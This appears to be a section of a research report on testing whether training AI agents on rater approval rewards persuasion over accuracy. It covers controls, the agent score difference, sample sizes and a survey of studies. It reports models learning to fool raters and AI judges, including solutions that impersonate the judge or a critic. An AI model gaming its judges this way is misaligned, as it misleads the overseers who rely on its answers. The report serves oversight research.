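These measures show whether raters accept more wrong answers after training. To find out why, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers, each with strong and weak presentation | Raters accepted the answers for their content, not their presentation |
| Lay and expert panels judging the same answers | Nobody could have caught the errors from the evidence shown |
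| Evidence with and without the decisive counter-study | Raters ignore contrary evidence even when they see it |
| Questions with no true source | The agent misremembered a real source |
| Prompts matched for length | Longer answers simply have more room for claims and citations |
| An agent told to argue for the wrong answer | Raters would have rejected any wrong answer to these questions, however persuasive |

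The first control uses the same logic as the mock trials in which each side's expert presented the stronger study half the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to AI answers. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was right on half of them. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The table shows the share of answers that people adopted, along with d′ and c calculated from those shares.

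| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity (d′) is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, and their effect on sensitivity is small enough that it could be due to chance. Sources improved sensitivity and left people's tendency to accept answers almost unchanged.

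Approval rates would have misled a developer into choosing explanations over sources. Half the answers were right, but people accepted 80.5% of answers with only an explanation and 70.8% of answers with only sources.

The good result for sources depends on the links the researchers chose, which were real and mostly accurate even when the answer beside them was wrong. Anyone who opened a link therefore had a chance of finding the mistake. People opened at least one in about a quarter of cases. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. An agent that picks sources to suit its answer would remove this advantage.

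Poor sensitivity also appears outside trick questions about geography and the human body. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how much an assistant's claims, mostly about physics, probability and logic, changed the confidence of 123 people. True claims did not change their confidence significantly more than false ones, though a sample of that size could miss a modest difference.

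#### Lay raters, experts and missing evidence

Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary their human judges' ability. Researchers could do so by giving lay and expert panels the same answers, first with only the evidence raters see in training and then with the full sources.

If experts reject a wrong answer that lay raters accept after seeing the same screen, the lay raters lack knowledge, and hiring experts would help. If experts also accept it but reject it after reading the sources, the screen leaves out something important, and better-qualified raters won't solve the problem. If experts still accept it after reading the sources, the researchers should check their answer key.

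The control for missing evidence requires questions that a single study settles. Suppose three small trials found that a supplement prevents colds, and a much larger, better trial found that it doesn't. The agent receives all four papers. All the raters see the claim that the supplement works, but only half see the large trial. If raters accept the claim 30% of the time when they see that trial and 75% of the time when they don't, they can use contrary evidence when they have it. Researchers then count how often the agent includes the large trial before and after training. If the agent includes it less often after training, it has learned to leave out the evidence that would have changed the raters' minds.

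*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that true evidence can still mislead, so including the large trial may not be enough. An agent could mention the trial but present it as a minor exception. A third group of raters should therefore read a neutral summary of the trial written by the researchers.

#### Questions without a source

Questions with no true source are useful only if researchers can show that no source exists. Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented title and rejected it if any real title was a close match. A second program compared meanings and rejected titles too similar to the top search results. In a trial, this second check caught all 30 pairs of near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six pairs that were related but different, which is a safer mistake than missing a near-duplicate.

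The right response to such a question is to admit that no source could be found. *H* here is the rate at which judges accept that admission, and a low *H* would mean that the ratings penalize honesty. Naboulsi had no raters, so nobody measured *H*.

A length-matched prompt, like Naboulsi's, completes this part of the test. When raters judge answers, researchers should also compare those of similar length.

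#### Agents told to mislead

An agent told to argue for a wrong answer shows whether the test can detect persuasion. If raters reject nearly all of its answers, the questions are too easy, and a low *F* for the trained agent means little. This agent also supplies wrong answers when the trained agent makes few mistakes.

However, the instruction stops working with further training. Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems and then trained it for an AI judge's approval. At first it followed the instruction, though its output sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and became about as accurate as a model never given it. Apparently, solving the problem correctly was an easier way to get approval than defending a wrong answer.

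Deception that researchers deliberately train into a model may also differ from what a model picks up through ratings. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval.

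Before paying raters, researchers should also confirm that the agent could have become more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment it mostly could not, because the software had cut most of each story. Fluri and colleagues found that the imitation-trained model chose answer B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning began, an early sign of trouble that was easy to check.

### The agent score difference

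*H* and *F* describe the answers an agent happens to give. A developer may also want to know whether a rating procedure would reward the agent for being honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference. They run the procedure twice on each question, telling the agent to argue for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in the other. After each run, the judge states the probability that the agent's answer is correct. Then

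agent score difference = log(p_right) − log(p_wrong)

If the judge gives the honest agent a probability of 0.8 and the deceptive one 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive value means that honesty earns more reward, and zero means that it makes no difference. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If acceptance rates are treated as probabilities, the value for the agent that learned to persuade is roughly 0.98 before training and 0.11 after. By then, training on these raters' judgments would hardly favour right answers.

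Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a procedure that does no checking can score well on the usual measure, the judge's accuracy. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be over 90% accurate. But the agent would earn full marks whether it lied or told the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero.

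They compared several procedures on 100 such problems, with a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. This time they used a version of the measure equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A single one-sided argument, their stand-in for ordinary training on ratings, scored 1.23, and a judge that decided without input from any agent scored 1.24. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because questioning the agent made this judge easier to mislead.

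The judge's high score without help shows that it could solve many of the problems itself, so these figures are weak evidence about judges who can't. The method also assumes that a model told to deceive behaves like one that has learned to deceive, and it needs honest probabilities from the judge. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence but designed the bonuses to discourage an answer of 50%, so they warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. Reducing each rater's pay in proportion to the squared error of their estimates would avoid this, because raters would then earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

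### How many answers a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of wrong answers they need from each copy of the agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350

Only wrong answers count towards the 350, so an agent with 60% accuracy would have to answer about 880 questions, and one with 95% accuracy about 7,000. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, takes nearly 1,400 wrong answers per copy. Detecting a rise as large as the 24 points in Wen and colleagues' reading task takes only about 60.

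The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but a rater's verdicts are likely to be correlated because some raters accept more wrong answers than others. If each rater judged 20 wrong answers and the correlation between verdicts from the same rater was 0.05, the researchers would need almost twice as many verdicts.

A test needs several training runs, because results can differ between runs and more raters can't make up for that. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Gemma model in five separate runs on its own approval of its answers to school mathematics problems. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the training raised approval without significantly changing accuracy or that it did not raise approval.

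A change in accuracy can also distort the comparison. If training fixes the easy mistakes, the remaining wrong answers will be on harder questions, where any agent may fool raters more easily. *F* would then rise even if the agent had learned nothing about persuasion. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only questions that both copies got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, but that leaves fewer answers.

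### Questions that nobody can check

The main objection to such tests is that they need known answers, while the concern is greatest for questions nobody can check. An agent could do well on mathematics and still learn to mislead people about disputed research. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own results, writing that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound reasoning when there is no objective answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that procedures that do well on their benchmark may work only where the truth is known.

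One reply is to use questions that the raters can't answer themselves but other people can. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it the following year. People with less expertise use a model to try to match the performance of people with more. Lay raters judging specialist medical answers are in much the same position as experts judging answers beyond their own field, except that a specialist can mark the lay raters' results.

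Researchers can also use questions whose answers are not yet known but soon will be. They could ask an agent whether a published finding will hold up in a replication already under way, have raters judge its answer and evidence, and score everything when the result comes out. Neither the agent nor the raters could have looked up the answer beforehand. This method is slow and covers only questions that events will settle.

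Another test is to make the questions progressively harder and measure how *F* changes. Difficulty matters because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the agent's error rate, so an agent that is usually right has few wrong answers that could win approval. On TruthfulQA, where Zhou's model started out 89% truthful, training produced no gap. On school mathematics, where the model wasn't allowed to reason before answering, accuracy was about 20% and the gap reached 74 points. A test with only questions the agent finds easy would have missed the problem. If *F* rises steadily as questions get harder, it would be rash to assume that it stops rising on questions that have no answer key.

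These replies only partly answer the objection. It still applies when an agent passes, because the agent may mislead people about matters that nobody can check. But it does little to make a failure less worrying, since there is no good reason to expect better behaviour where errors are harder to catch. On questions of value, which may have no right answer, researchers can test only the factual claims the agent makes along the way.

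### Which tests researchers had run by late 2026

Researchers had run most parts of this test by late 2026, but in separate studies. Zhou's study comes closest to the core design, though its judge was an AI model. A small Qwen model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them itself, and training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The study used an answer key only for scoring, and the judge never saw it. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

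In the run for which Zhou gives the full breakdown, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. As a result, d′ fell from 1.41 to 0.50 and c fell from −1.09 to −1.56, which is the pattern for persuasion. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, no such gap appeared.

Zhou also tried to fix the problem by changing the judge. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. A simpler change, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, worked much better. That judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the answer. But it could solve 93% of the problems on its own, and a lay rater who doesn't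 know the answer to a medical question couldn't use this method.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tracked an AI judge throughout training. They compared its verdicts with hidden answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. (For the 60% agent that learned to persuade, the coefficient would fall from 0.50 to 0.17.) Without a critic, the coefficient declined steadily. The hidden answers also helped the researchers see which tricks were working. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or a critic.

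The same team also showed the judge two solutions side by side, the usual format for human raters. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This is a single result with an AI judge, but it is a reason to test the format on people.

Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is the nearest equivalent with human judges. The study of explanations and sources paired both right and wrong answers with each kind of presentation, but did not train a model. Naboulsi included questions without a source and prompts matched for length, but used no raters. Elasky and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and unaided judging as ways to label answers for training, but did not train a model on the labels.

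None of these studies showed the same answers to lay and expert panels, or removed a decisive counter-study from the evidence. They also didn't train an agent to quote genuine sources and then measure how often lay raters accepted its right and wrong answers. That would be the most important test of GopherCite's method.
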